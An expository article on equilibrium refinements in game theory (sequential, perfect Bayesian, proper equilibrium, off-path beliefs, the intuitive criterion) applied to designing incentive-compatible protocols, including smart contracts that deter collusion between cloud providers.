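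Perfect Bayesian equilibrium lies between subgame perfect and sequential equilibrium in strictness. Like sequential equilibrium, it consists of strategies and beliefs and requires sequential rationality, but it restricts off-path beliefs less. Game theorists use the name for several definitions. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adopts one by Bonanno, which ranks all the points in the tree by plausibility instead of using trembles. A player gives positive probability only to the most plausible points in its information set.

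That ranking can allow beliefs that no trembles could produce. In the three-player game above, it allows player 3 to believe that player 2 went up if player 1 went left, and down if player 1 went right. Player 2 could not see player 1's move, so no trembles by player 2 could produce both beliefs, and the consistency condition excludes the pair.

Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is stricter than sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, trembles only determine the beliefs, and each strategy has to be best against opponents who make no further mistakes. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium also requires each strategy to be best while the trembles are present. In the version without beliefs, Etessami's definition of trembling-hand perfection requires every action that a player uses more than rarely to be an exact best response to the trembling strategies, not just a near-best one.

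The difference matters when testing is free. Take the trading game in which a faulty item costs the buyer 1, and let the buyer also choose to test the item at no cost and pay only if it works. If the seller always ships the good item, the buyer gets 3 whether he tests first or releases payment untested, so "ship good, release untested" is part of a sequential equilibrium. But if a fraction ε of parcels are faulty by mistake, releasing untested gives 3 − 4ε and testing gives 3 − 3ε. Testing is strictly better for every positive ε, so only the equilibrium with testing is trembling-hand perfect. If the test had even a tiny cost, releasing untested would be best once mistakes were rare enough.

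Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced, is also stricter than sequential equilibrium and rules out releasing untested in this example. A player in a quasi-perfect equilibrium allows for other players' mistakes but assumes that it will carry out its own later moves correctly, whereas a player in a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium allows for its own later mistakes too. Etessami explains that neither notion implies the other.

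### Finding and checking equilibria by computer

In theory, sequential equilibria are no harder to compute than Nash equilibria. Etessami proved that approximating a sequential equilibrium of a game with three or more players, to any chosen precision, is as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game in which each player moves once. Each problem can be efficiently converted into the other, but nobody knows a fast general method for either. Earlier algorithms by Miltersen and Sørensen compute sequential equilibria of two-player games.

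In practice the difficulty is mostly with consistency. The definition requires a sequence of trembles to exist but does not say how to find one. Graf and colleagues built a solver that avoids the search by turning both conditions into polynomial equations and inequalities, following an idea by Kohlberg and Reny. The probability of reaching a point is a product of action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and consistency becomes a question about a system of linear equations. Finitely many polynomial equations settle that question. In the three-player game, if player 3 believes "up" with probability $p$ after a left move and $r$ after a right move, one of these equations is

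$$p(1 - r) = r(1 - p),$$

which holds only if $p = r$.

The solver then uses the algebra program Mathematica to describe all solutions exactly, even when there are infinitely many. It can also keep some payoffs as unknowns, so a designer could ask which deposits make honest behaviour an equilibrium. According to Graf and colleagues, it is the first tool that finds every sequential equilibrium of a general finite game in symbolic form.

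The solver can handle only small games. To write down the equations, it considers up to $3^M$ cases, where $M$ is the number of actions plus the number of pairs of points that share an information set. The trading game has 729 cases, while Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and two players, has at least $3^{36}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$, before pruning. The time needed to solve the equations also grows doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. The solver handles small signalling games and the three-player game that Selten designed to show the limits of subgame perfection. Graf and colleagues hoped that further improvements would let it solve Kuhn poker.

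Cao and Dang compute one equilibrium numerically instead of finding all of them. Their method starts from an artificial game whose only solution is easy to calculate, then gradually changes it into the real game, following the solution along a smooth path that ends at a sequential equilibrium. They solved ten random games of each size on a server with two processors and 512 gigabytes of memory. The faster of their two versions took the following times.

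| Players | Information sets | Actions at each | Average time (seconds) | Fastest to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 65 | 50 to 97 |
| 2 | 128 | 2 | 681 | 386 to 1,283 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 or 25 | 189 | 142 to 253 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 to 5 | 29 | 17 to 63 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 to 5 | 2,226 | 581 to 8,207 |

The seven-player games took over three times as long on average as two-player games with eight times as many information sets. The method was also more accurate than the routine in Gambit, a standard game-theory package. In a game where the equilibrium probability of one action is exactly 2/7, or 0.285714, Gambit returned 0.284830 and the new method returned 0.285710. These games are small, and in the worst case, following such a path is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

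Larger games become manageable if the analyst settles for perfect Bayesian equilibrium. To find such equilibria, Konicki and colleagues adapted counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program repeatedly plays a game against itself and shifts each decision towards actions that would have done better. In tests on about 2,000 two-player games with payoffs of around 10, the most a player could gain by changing one action at any information set averaged about 0.01 after 500 rounds, and 0.007 to 0.010 after 5,000. The adapted method usually took longer than the ordinary one, which finds unrefined Nash equilibria, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude. Their proof that the method converges covers only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which excludes most protocols, including a sale that benefits both sides.

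A protocol designer usually has an easier problem than the one these programs solve, because the protocol already specifies the strategies. Graf and colleagues' test needs only one of the $3^M$ cases to check whether a given assessment is consistent, and the one-shot principle reduces the rest of the work to a list of comparisons.

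## How far can beliefs about moves that never happen be trusted?

A sequential equilibrium can depend on what a party would believe after a move that nobody expects. Experience cannot correct such a belief, because the move never happens while everyone follows the equilibrium, so the definition has to exclude unreasonable beliefs. Its consistency condition excludes some of them, but it allows others that are hard to defend, and in some games it requires them.

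### What consistency adds to Bayes' rule

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.1, and neither of two parties can see whether it is. Party 1 can stop, which gives each party a payoff of 1, or continue. If party 1 continues, party 2 either rejects the machine, which gives both parties 0, or accepts it, which gives party 1 a payoff of 2 and gives party 2 either 2 if the machine works or −4 if it is faulty. If party 2 thinks the machine is faulty with probability *p*, its expected payoff from accepting is 2 − 6*p*, so it accepts whenever *p* is below 1/3.

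"Stop, reject" is a Nash equilibrium, since party 1 would get 0 instead of 1 by continuing. It also passes the weakest test that involves beliefs, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches. At other information sets, each action only has to be best under some belief. Play never reaches party 2 in this equilibrium, so party 2 may believe anything, including that the machine is certainly faulty, which makes rejecting its best response.

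That belief makes no sense. Party 1 does not know whether the machine is faulty, so its decision to continue is no evidence either way. Party 1 must therefore tremble with the same probability ε in both cases, and consistency forces party 2 to keep the original odds:

$$\frac{0.1\,\varepsilon}{0.1\,\varepsilon + 0.9\,\varepsilon} = 0.1.$$

Accepting is then worth 1.4 to party 2, so party 2 accepts, and party 1 does better by continuing. "Stop, reject" is not part of any sequential equilibrium. Ray's *Sequential Games with Incomplete Information* (2006) makes the same point using a game with two equally likely hidden states.

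In 1991, Fudenberg and Tirole wrote a similar rule into their definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, without using trembles. Their definition covers finite games in which everyone sees all past moves and the only hidden facts are the players' types, meaning what each player privately knows about itself. According to Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025), beliefs about a player's type may change only in response to that player's own actions, and they must follow Bayes' rule where it applies and treat different players' types as independent. An analyst can fit the machine into this scheme by treating its condition as the type of a third player who never acts. Party 1's move then cannot change party 2's belief about the machine's condition.

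Many games fall outside that class. One of Watson's examples can be retold as a story about product testing. A product is good or bad with equal probability. A company chooses a test without knowing whether the product is good, and a buyer sees the choice and the result. Approving a good product gives the buyer 1, approving a bad one gives −2, and refusing gives 0. The company's best test always passes a good product and passes a bad one half the time. A product that passes then has a two-in-three chance of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to approve, so the company gets approval three times in four.

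The weak test also allows an equilibrium in which the company chooses a perfectly accurate test and gets approval only half the time. The buyer would treat any other choice of test as proof that the product is bad, even though the company knows no more about the product than the buyer does. Watson observes that much published work excludes such equilibria without stating the assumption that excludes them.

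Watson's own remedy, plain consistency, also avoids trembles, which analysts rarely use because they are cumbersome in complex games. Roughly, it requires that when a player regards two things as independent and is surprised by only one of them, the player still updates its belief about the other in the ordinary way. In the machine game, party 1's move is a surprise but the machine's condition is not, so the probability of a fault stays at 0.1.

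Consistency also limits what a player may infer about other players. Suppose an installer, rather than chance, determines the machine's condition, and in equilibrium the installer supplies a working one. If party 1 then continues unexpectedly, party 2 must still believe that the machine works. Party 1's deviation is enough to explain why party 2 has the move, so party 2 may not assume that the installer deviated too. Ray compares this to Occam's razor.

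The same principle can exclude suspicions that a protocol's users might reasonably have. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) describes a game that can be read as a signing protocol. Four parties should each sign a message, and a fifth learns only that exactly two did not. The principle allows the fifth to be certain that parties 1 and 2 failed to sign, but not to split its belief evenly between "1 and 2" and "3 and 4", as it might if it suspected that the members of each pair were partners. Independent mistakes that made both pairs likely would also make mixed pairs such as "1 and 3" likely.

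### What consistency leaves open

The trading game shows how much freedom remains in choosing beliefs. Suppose the buyer loses 2, instead of gaining 1, by releasing the payment for a faulty item. If *g* is the probability that the parcel contains the good item, the expected payoff from releasing is 5*g* − 2, so the buyer releases only if *g* is at least 2/5. As with the smaller loss of 1, "stay out, block" is part of a sequential equilibrium, because trembles can make sending the faulty item the more likely mistake.

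Shipping the good item earns the seller 1 more than shipping the faulty one, whatever the buyer does, so a seller who shipped on purpose would ship the good item. Consistency does not reflect this, because it does not depend on payoffs. Ray asks whether trembles are random mistakes or partly controlled errors, in which case those that lower the player's payoff more should be rarer.

Myerson built the second idea into a stricter notion, proper equilibrium, in which a mistake that hurts a player more must be far less likely than one that hurts the player less. When the buyer blocks, shipping the good item leaves the seller 1 worse off than staying out, and shipping the faulty item leaves the seller 2 worse off. The buyer must then be almost certain that an unexpected parcel is good, so the buyer releases the payment and the bad equilibrium disappears. But Milchtaich gives games in which even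 a proper equilibrium depends on one of several equally reasonable beliefs.

### Reading a purpose into a deviation

Under forward induction, a player treats an unexpected move as deliberate and considers what the other player could have hoped to gain from it. A seller who ships gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1, so the seller must expect the buyer to release the payment. Given that expectation, the seller's payoff is highest from shipping the good item. The buyer should therefore conclude that the item is good and release the payment.

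Sometimes this reasoning contradicts a belief that consistency requires. In another of Milchtaich's games, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 0, or go in. If player 1 goes in, each player chooses left or right without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 1 if both choose left, −1 if both choose right, and −2 or −3 if their choices differ. In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 stays out because both would choose right. If player 1 went in anyway, consistency would require player 2 to believe that player 1 still intended to choose right. Yet going in and choosing right is worse for player 1 than staying out, whatever player 2 does, so the only sensible reason to go in is to choose left.

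Cho and Kreps proposed the best-known rule of this kind, the intuitive criterion, in 1987. It applies to signalling games, in which a sender who knows its own type sends a message and a receiver responds. Let $u_1(\theta, m, a)$ be the payoff to type $\theta$ from message $m$ and response $a$, and $u_1^*(\theta)$ its payoff in the equilibrium under test. Let $BR(T, m)$ be the responses to $m$ that are best for the receiver under some belief confined to types in the set $T$. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sets it out, the receiver should consider only the types that could possibly gain, or at least not lose, by sending $m$:

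$$T^*(m) = \{\theta : \max_{a \in BR(\Theta, m)} u_1(\theta, m, a) \ge u_1^*(\theta)\},$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of all types. The equilibrium fails if some type $\theta$ would then be sure to gain from some message $m$:

$$\min_{a \in BR(T^*(m), m)} u_1(\theta, m, a) > u_1^*(\theta).$$

Cho and Kreps illustrated the rule with a stranger who orders breakfast while an onlooker considers picking a fight. The stranger is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. A strong stranger prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche. The stranger gains 1 from having the preferred breakfast and 2 from avoiding a fight. The onlooker wants to fight only a weak stranger.

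In one equilibrium, both types order quiche because the onlooker would fight anyone who ordered beer, believing that beer drinkers are weak. The weak type gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, so it has no reason to switch. The strong type gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. The onlooker should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is strong and choose not to fight, so the strong type will order beer. This argument rules out the quiche equilibrium but not the one in which both types order beer.

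Cho and Kreps motivated this reasoning by imagining a speech in which the deviating sender explains what its message must mean. One objection, which Wolitzky reports as the "Stiglitz critique", is that an analyst who lets players make such speeches should include them in the game. In the breakfast example, if beer now shows that a stranger is strong, the onlooker will fight anyone still ordering quiche. The weak type then gets 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so it orders beer too, and beer no longer shows that a stranger is strong. The outcome is still the beer equilibrium, but the inference that led to it was mistaken.

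The criterion can also reject equilibria that everyone prefers. In a model of education as a signal, an able worker produces 2 and a less able one produces 1. An amount *e* of education costs the able worker *e*/2 and the other *e*, and employers pay what they expect the worker to produce. In sequential equilibria where only able workers study, they may study any amount from 1 to 2, because employers may take anyone who studies less to be less able. The intuitive criterion leaves only the equilibrium with the least education, *e* = 1. It also rejects every equilibrium in which nobody studies, even if 99 workers in 100 are able. With that share of able workers, everyone would earn 1.99 if nobody studied, whereas in the surviving equilibrium able workers end up with 1.5 after the cost of education and the others with 1.

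For protocols, the more serious weakness of forward induction is that it assumes deviations have a sensible purpose. A malicious seller might ship the faulty item to hurt the buyer, and a seller with broken software might ship it for no reason. A buyer who relied on forward induction would pay in both cases.

Other theorists change the game so that fewer beliefs are needed. If the receiver sees messages with some noise, everything it might see is possible in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule always applies. Denti instead assumes that the receiver must pay a little to observe the message. A receiver will not pay to detect something that never happens, so it cannot carry out the threat against beer drinkers. Wolitzky proves that the strong type then always orders beer, and that the weak type almost always does too as the cost of observing shrinks to zero. A third approach derives beliefs from a model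 in which players try unusual messages as they learn.

### Trembles and coherent explanations

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, argue that a perturbation can simply be a way of assigning probabilities to events that would otherwise have none, and need not represent a mistake. This is a reply to the common complaint that trembles are an artificial way to define rational play, since fully rational players do not make mistakes.

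Milchtaich offers a further defence by showing that trembles lead to much the same beliefs as a search for simple explanations. A set of deviations is minimal if it brings play to an information set but would not do so with any deviation removed. Each minimal set gives one possible explanation and, through Bayes' rule, one belief. Milchtaich proves that every consistent belief at an information set is a weighted average of these beliefs. But the simplest explanation is not always the most likely. If a client learns that at least one of its two backup servers has failed, it must believe that exactly one has, which may be wrong if both servers share a power supply.

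Kreps and Ramey found a counterexample to the 1982 paper's claim that every consistent belief is structurally consistent, meaning that a single hypothesis about the players' strategies can explain it. In their counterexample, chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and nobody learns the order. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, and in every Nash equilibrium both quit, so player 2 never gets to move.

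Player 2's equilibrium plan is reasonable only if player 2, when it unexpectedly gets the move, thinks that either of the others may have proceeded. For a single hypothesis about their strategies to explain this belief, both must proceed some of the time. Players 1 and 3 do not know whether they are moving first or last, so whichever moves last would also sometimes proceed. But player 2's plan assumes that the last player quits, which contradicts its belief about the earlier move.

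Kreps and Ramey resolve this by allowing mixtures of hypotheses, so player 2 may believe that either player 1 or player 3 deviated, without knowing which. This belief correlates the two players' deviations, since one excludes the other, but it is an ordinary belief for someone who knows that one of two people made a mistake.

### Small doubts about payoffs

An analyst who rejects an equilibrium assumes that the model's payoffs are right and that all the players know them. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, ask what happens if these assumptions are only almost certain to hold.

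In the changed trading game, suppose that one seller in a thousand enjoys cheating and ships the faulty item whatever the buyer does. If ordinary sellers stay out, every parcel comes from a cheat, so the buyer blocks the payment, and ordinary sellers are right to stay out. Bayes' rule alone now gives the pessimistic belief, without any tremble. The forward-induction argument against that belief also fails, because the cheats do gain by shipping the faulty item.

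This kind of doubt does not affect the original trading game, in which releasing the payment always gave the buyer a higher payoff than blocking it. A buyer who knows its own payoffs will release the payment whatever kind of seller it faces. But suppose that one seller in a thousand has stolen goods that it wants to get rid of at any price, and that a buyer who releases the payment for them loses 5 when the police come. Only the seller knows which goods are stolen. If ordinary sellers stay out, every parcel contains stolen goods, so the buyer should block. The equilibrium in which ordinary sellers stay out and buyers block failed under every belief in the original game, but this small chance of stolen goods makes it reasonable.

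Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this works for every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. They construct a game that differs from the original only with an arbitrarily small probability, and in which each player would strictly lose by departing from the equilibrium in any way that could affect play. In this game, each player has a small chance of being "crazy" and sticking to some fixed strategy. If one player is crazy, the others' payoffs change so that they want to follow the equilibrium. A sane player who sees an unexpected move therefore concludes that someone is crazy and responds as planned.

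This lets a player know more about another player's payoffs than that player does, and Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find it too permissive. If each player's private information concerns only its own payoffs and is independent of the others', fewer equilibria survive. Some of these still violate subgame perfection, because a player who sees one deviation may reasonably expect the same person to deviate again. *A structure theorem for rationalizability with application to robust predictions of refinements* (2007) goes further and shows that the only robust predictions of a refinement are those the analyst could have made without it.

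These results weaken any claim that a bad equilibrium cannot occur. They also cast doubt on good equilibria that depend on penalties nobody expects to impose, because a small chance of something the designer left out can determine what the punishing party believes.

### Infinitely many actions

Consistency requires trembles that give every action a positive probability. This is impossible if a player can choose any real number between 0 and 1, because a probability distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many numbers. Myerson and Reny show that replacing the continuum with a fine grid can give the wrong answer.

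In one example, chance picks 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1, who does not see the pick, chooses a number *x* from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees *x* if chance picked 1 and *x*² if chance picked 2, then guesses which was picked. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 whenever player 2 guesses 1. On any finite grid, player 1 can choose the largest number below 1. This number is not the square of any number on the grid, so player 2 correctly guesses 1 on seeing it, and player 1's expected payoff is 1/4. With all real numbers available, player 1 could instead choose the square root of that number and fool player 2 three times in four. Player 2 therefore could not take the number as a sign that chance picked 1, and player 1's payoff in any Nash equilibrium is 0.

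Trembling only the players' actions also distorts beliefs. Suppose player 2 sees a number that came either from player 1 or from a random draw in which each number has probability zero. Player 1's trembles give the number positive probability, so player 2 would always conclude that player 1 chose it, even if player 1 almost never chooses a number. Myerson and Reny therefore perturb chance as well, using generalised sequences in which every action eventually gets positive probability. The resulting equilibria exist in a large class of infinite games. In finite games where every chance event has positive probability, their limits are exactly the sequential equilibria. But perturbing chance freely can create unintuitive equilibria, so the analyst has to restrict those perturbations too. Fabbri and Moroni show that in many infinite games, any amount of individual noise in what players observe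 guarantees a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

Milchtaich doubts that the continuum is more than a modelling convenience, since nobody can transmit an arbitrary real number in finite time. This is a good reply for digital protocols, where every message has a finite length and every payment is a whole number of some smallest unit. The analyst still has to use the actual set of messages the protocol allows, because a proof that covers only round numbers may fail against a party that can send other numbers.

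### Deterrence that works under any belief

Since off-path beliefs are so uncertain, a designer should prefer penalties that the punishing party would want to impose whatever it believed. Milchtaich calls strategies an agnostic sequential equilibrium if they form a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief system, not just one. In the changed trading game, "ship good, release" passes, because the buyer always receives a parcel and Bayes' rule fixes its belief. "Stay out, block" fails, because it needs a pessimistic buyer. A simple sufficient condition is that the planned behaviour is best at every point of each information set:

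$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^* \mid x) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^* \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } I \text{ and every } s_i.$$

Expected payoffs are averages over these points, so a plan that is best at each of them is best under any belief.

The repaired file-storage protocol illustrates the difference. The contract pays a client who proves a loss 40 whatever the cause, so complaining is always worth it. Suppose the contract instead paid the 40 only for deliberate deletion, but still confiscated the deposit in both cases. Complaining would then leave the client with −10 after a deletion and −50 after a disk failure, compared with −20 for keeping quiet. The client would complain only if it thought deletion was at least three times as likely as disk failure.

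Honest storage is still part of a sequential equilibrium, because trembles can justify that suspicion. Forward induction also supports the suspicion, since an operator earns more by deleting the file (90) than by using a bad disk (70). But suppose that one honest operator in a thousand loses a file by accident, and the client cannot tell an accident from the other causes. Missing files now occur on the equilibrium path, so a client who expects operators to be honest must conclude that the loss was an accident, and keeps quiet. The operator can then delete files and keep its deposit. If the client instead followed the original rule and complained whenever a file was missing, honesty would remain the operator's best choice, and accidents would cost an honest operator 0.1 on average in lost deposits.

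Beliefs can also determine how the parties divide a gain. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow one. Player 1 knows which and offers to sell the information to player 2, who may open only one box. Any price from 0 to 1/2 can occur in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because player 2 may take any other price as a sign that the dollar is in the blue box and refuse to pay it. If player 2's refusals have to make sense under every reasonable belief, only a price of 1/2 remains.

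Belief-proof penalties are not always available, and some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Sometimes the designer can make honesty the best choice however the other party responds, so the proof does not need to specify the response. The designer can also give the punishing party better evidence, as with the test in the camera sale. When neither approach works, the security proof should state the off-path beliefs it uses, so that others can judge whether a real user would hold them.

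## How does a proof that rational parties will not deviate work?

To prove that rational parties will follow a protocol, a designer draws the game that the protocol creates, works out every payoff, and solves the game from the end backwards. Dong and colleagues did this in 2017 for a client who pays two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares their answers. Their proof is short enough to check by hand. They also found a way to defeat their own first contract and repaired the design.

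The client wants to know that an answer is right without redoing the work. A cloud can attach a cryptographic proof of correctness, but producing one typically takes between a thousand and a billion times the work of the task itself. Comparing answers from several clouds is cheaper. But Dong and colleagues estimate that moving to the cloud saved a business only 50 to 69 per cent of its computing costs, so paying three clouds would usually cost more than doing the work in-house. Paying two clouds still leaves a small saving, but if they agree on the same wrong answer, the client won't notice.

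### The Prisoner's contract

Dong and colleagues' basic scheme is a smart contract that they call the Prisoner's contract. It works as follows.

1. The client offers each cloud a fee *w*, and each cloud puts down a deposit *d*.
2. Each cloud submits an answer before a deadline.
3. If the answers match, each cloud receives its fee and gets its deposit back.
4. If the answers differ, or one is missing, the client calls a trusted arbiter, who redoes the computation for a fee *ch* and names the cheats.
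5. A cheat loses its deposit. If only one cloud cheated, the honest one also receives a bonus of *d* − *ch* from the cheat's deposit, and the rest pays the arbiter.

Suppose the fee is 15, the computation costs a cloud *c* = 10, the arbiter charges 40 and the deposit is 60. A cloud can compute the correct answer, send a wrong answer it agreed on with the other cloud, or do something else, such as sending a different wrong answer or nothing. Only computing the correct answer costs it anything. The table gives the first cloud's payoff and then the second's.

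| First cloud sends | Second sends correct answer | Second sends agreed wrong answer | Second does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5, 5 | 25, −60 | 25, −60 |
| Agreed wrong answer | −60, 25 | 15, 15 | −60, −60 |
| Something else | −60, 25 | −60, −60 | −60, −60 |

The payoff of 25 for being the only honest cloud appears throughout the proof, so Dong and colleagues give it a letter:

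$$z = w - c + d - ch = 15 - 10 + 60 - 40 = 25.$$

In the game tree, the first cloud moves, then the second moves without seeing the first's move, so the second cloud has one information set with three points. The client and the arbiter are not players because they follow fixed rules in the model.

Each cloud does best to send the correct answer whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than −60 if the other is honest, 25 rather than 15 if the other sends the agreed wrong answer, and 25 rather than −60 if the other does something else. If both cheated together, each would get 15 instead of the 5 they get for honesty, but each could then get 25 by betraying the other. The contract is named after the prisoner's dilemma, which has this structure. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (1/2)*, the team's informal account, explains that a cloud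 invited to collude can accept and then send the correct answer anyway.

Dong and colleagues prove that the game has a unique sequential equilibrium, in which both clouds send the correct answer. They give each action an unknown probability and use Bayes' rule to write the second cloud's beliefs in terms of the first cloud's probabilities. They then work backwards to find the probabilities that maximise each cloud's expected payoff. To show consistency, they let each cloud take each of the two wrong actions with probability 1/*k*. The second cloud then believes that the first was honest with probability (*k* − 2)/*k*, which approaches 1 as *k* grows.

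The result depends on the condition *d* > *c* + *ch*, which makes *z* larger than *w*, so a cloud earns more by being honest when the other cheats than by cheating too. With a deposit of 45 instead of 60, *z* would be only 10. A cloud that expected the other to send the agreed wrong answer would then get 15 by sending it too and 10 by being honest, so cheating together would be an equilibrium, as would being honest together. A designer who checked only that honesty was an equilibrium would approve either deposit, although the smaller one also allows an equilibrium in which the client pays for a wrong answer.

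### The Colluder's contract

The Prisoner's contract works because neither cloud can trust the other's promise to cheat. But smart contracts can also make such promises binding, so Dong and colleagues wrote a second contract that the clouds could use against the client. One cloud, the leader, proposes a wrong answer and offers the other cloud, the follower, a bribe *b* to send it too. Each puts down a further deposit *t*, and a cloud that does not send the agreed answer forfeits its deposit to the one that does. If both break the agreement, each gets its money back.

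Suppose the bribe is 4 and the collusion deposit is 90. Once both clouds have signed, their payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| Leader sends | Follower sends correct answer | Follower sends agreed wrong answer | Follower does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5, 5 | −69, 34 | 25, −60 |
| Agreed wrong answer | 30, −65 | 11, 19 | 30, −150 |
| Something else | −60, 25 | −154, 34 | −60, −60 |

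For example, if the leader sends the wrong answer and the follower betrays the leader, the follower earns 25 from the client but forfeits 90 to the leader, for a net payoff of −65. The leader loses 60 to the client but collects the 90, for a net payoff of 30.

Sending the wrong answer is now best for each cloud whatever the other does. The leader expects 11 from colluding and the follower expects 19, while each would get 5 without the side contract, so the leader proposes it and the follower signs. This is the unique sequential equilibrium when *d* > *c* + *ch*, *b* < *c* and *t* > *z* + *d* − *b*. The condition on the bribe ensures that the leader keeps some of the cost it saves by not computing. The condition on the collusion deposit, here *t* > 81, ensures that the follower sends the agreed answer even if it thinks the leader might not.

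A much smaller deposit would still make collusion an equilibrium. The figures in the table imply that with any *t* above 10, neither cloud gains by betraying a partner that keeps its word. But with *t* = 20, for instance, two clouds that had signed would also be in equilibrium if both sent the correct answer, since a cloud that expected the other to be honest would lose by cheating. The larger deposit removes this second equilibrium, so the colluders need a unique equilibrium for the same reason the client does.

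This game also shows why Dong and colleagues needed more than Nash equilibrium. Suppose the follower plans to refuse any invitation to collude, and the leader never makes one. The leader cannot gain by inviting a cloud that will refuse, and the follower loses nothing by planning to refuse if no invitation comes, so this is a Nash equilibrium with an honest outcome. But a follower who did receive an invitation would get 19 by accepting and 5 by refusing. A designer who checked only for Nash equilibrium could mistake the honest equilibrium for evidence that the Prisoner's contract was safe.

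### The Traitor's contract

The client could respond by offering a larger reward for honesty, and the clouds could then raise their collusion deposit. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* calls this an endless loop. Dong and colleagues avoid it by paying a cloud to report the collusion while appearing to go along with it.

The follower waits until the leader has signed the Colluder's contract and locked in its money. Before signing it too, the follower reports the plan to the client, and they sign a Traitor's contract. The client puts in *w* + 2*d* − *ch*, or 95, and the follower puts in 40 as security against a false report. The follower then signs the Colluder's contract, computes the correct answer and gives it to the client under the Traitor's contract, but sends the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract.

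After a report, the client always calls the arbiter, who finds that both clouds sent wrong answers, so both lose their deposits of 60. Neither broke the Colluder's contract, so the follower keeps its collusion deposit and collects the bribe. The client's 95 exceeds the follower's lost deposit. The follower ends up with −60 + 95 − 10 + 4 = 29, and the leader with −60 − 4 = −64.

The client also benefits, because it collects 120 in deposits and pays 40 to the arbiter and 95 to the follower. It therefore gets a correct answer for 15, half of what it would have paid two honest clouds.

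Solving the game backwards takes four steps.

1. Once both clouds have signed, the follower does best to send the agreed wrong answer, whether or not it has reported the plan.
2. The follower gains by reporting. If the leader sends the agreed answer, the follower gets 29 by reporting and handing over the correct result, 19 by keeping quiet, and −56 by reporting but handing over a wrong result. Reporting with the correct result is also best if the leader does anything else.
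3. The follower therefore accepts any invitation, since accepting and reporting brings 29 and refusing brings 5.
4. The leader gets −64 if it starts a collusion and 5 if it does not, so it never starts one.

The clouds must also have no reason to report a collusion that never happened. Dong and colleagues solve a separate game for the case in which nobody has signed a Colluder's contract. A cloud that makes a false report while the other is honest loses its security deposit of 40 and ends with −35 instead of 5. If the other cloud cheats without any agreement, a cloud that reports gets 25, the same as an honest cloud that doesn't report. In the unique sequential equilibrium of this game, nobody reports and both clouds send the correct answer. Dong and colleagues conclude that the full game also has a unique sequential equilibrium, in which the leader never proposes a collusion and each cloud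 earns 5.

The leader therefore proposes no collusion because the follower would report it, so in equilibrium there is nothing to report and the client never pays the 95. The amount must still be large enough to make the follower want to report. Without the Traitor's contract, a follower who reported would lose 60 to the client if it sent the wrong answer, or 90 to the leader if it sent the right one. It would end with −56 or −65, compared with 19 for keeping quiet. A plan to report would then be an empty threat, like the unrewarded complaint in the file-storage example. It could still support a Nash equilibrium in which the leader proposes no collusion, but not a sequential equilibrium.

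One of the stated conditions is slightly too weak. Dong and colleagues describe the leader as sending the agreed wrong answer if a collusion ever starts. If the follower has reported, the leader gets −64 by sending the wrong answer and 25 − *t* − 4 by sending the correct one. The wrong answer is therefore better only if *t* is above 85, but their condition only requires *t* to be above 81. With *t* = 83, a leader who had started a collusion would switch to the correct answer and lose 62 instead of 64. The leader still prefers never to start, so the conclusion holds, but the equilibrium strategies in the lemma are wrong for deposits between 81 and 85.

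### Which steps need beliefs

Dong and colleagues state every result in terms of sequential equilibrium, but most of the argument would work with simpler tools. Dominance is enough for the Prisoner's contract because, as they note in their proof, honesty is strictly dominant for both clouds. Play reaches every information set in that game whatever the clouds do, so its sequential equilibria are exactly its Nash equilibria.

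For the Colluder's contract, the honest Nash equilibrium fails where the follower decides whether to accept an invitation. The follower knows exactly where it is in the game tree, so a subgame starts there, and subgame perfection rules out the plan to refuse.

Subgame perfection also gives the right outcome when all three contracts are available. Even the Nash condition alone ensures that no collusion takes place in equilibrium. If the leader proposed collusion with any positive probability, the follower's best response would be to accept and report it, so the leader would lose by proposing it.

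With a collusion deposit of 90, the prescribed action is at least as good as any other at every point of every information set. The honest equilibrium is therefore agnostic in Milchtaich's sense and remains an equilibrium under any beliefs.

Beliefs affect one detail of the uniqueness result. Suppose a cloud has falsely reported a collusion and handed the correct answer to the client, and must now decide what to send under the Prisoner's contract. If the other cloud is honest, sending the correct answer gives −35 and sending anything else gives −55. If the other cloud has cheated, every choice gives 25, so a cloud that was certain of this could send anything. Consistency excludes that certainty, because the cloud's own false report gives no evidence about what the other cloud did. Without consistency the game would have more equilibria, but all of them would have the same honest outcome.

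Beliefs matter more if the collusion deposit is between 81 and 85. With a deposit of 83, a leader who had started a collusion would send the wrong answer if it thought the chance of a report was below about 97 per cent, and the correct one otherwise. In the equilibrium, the follower always reports, so the leader is certain of a report.

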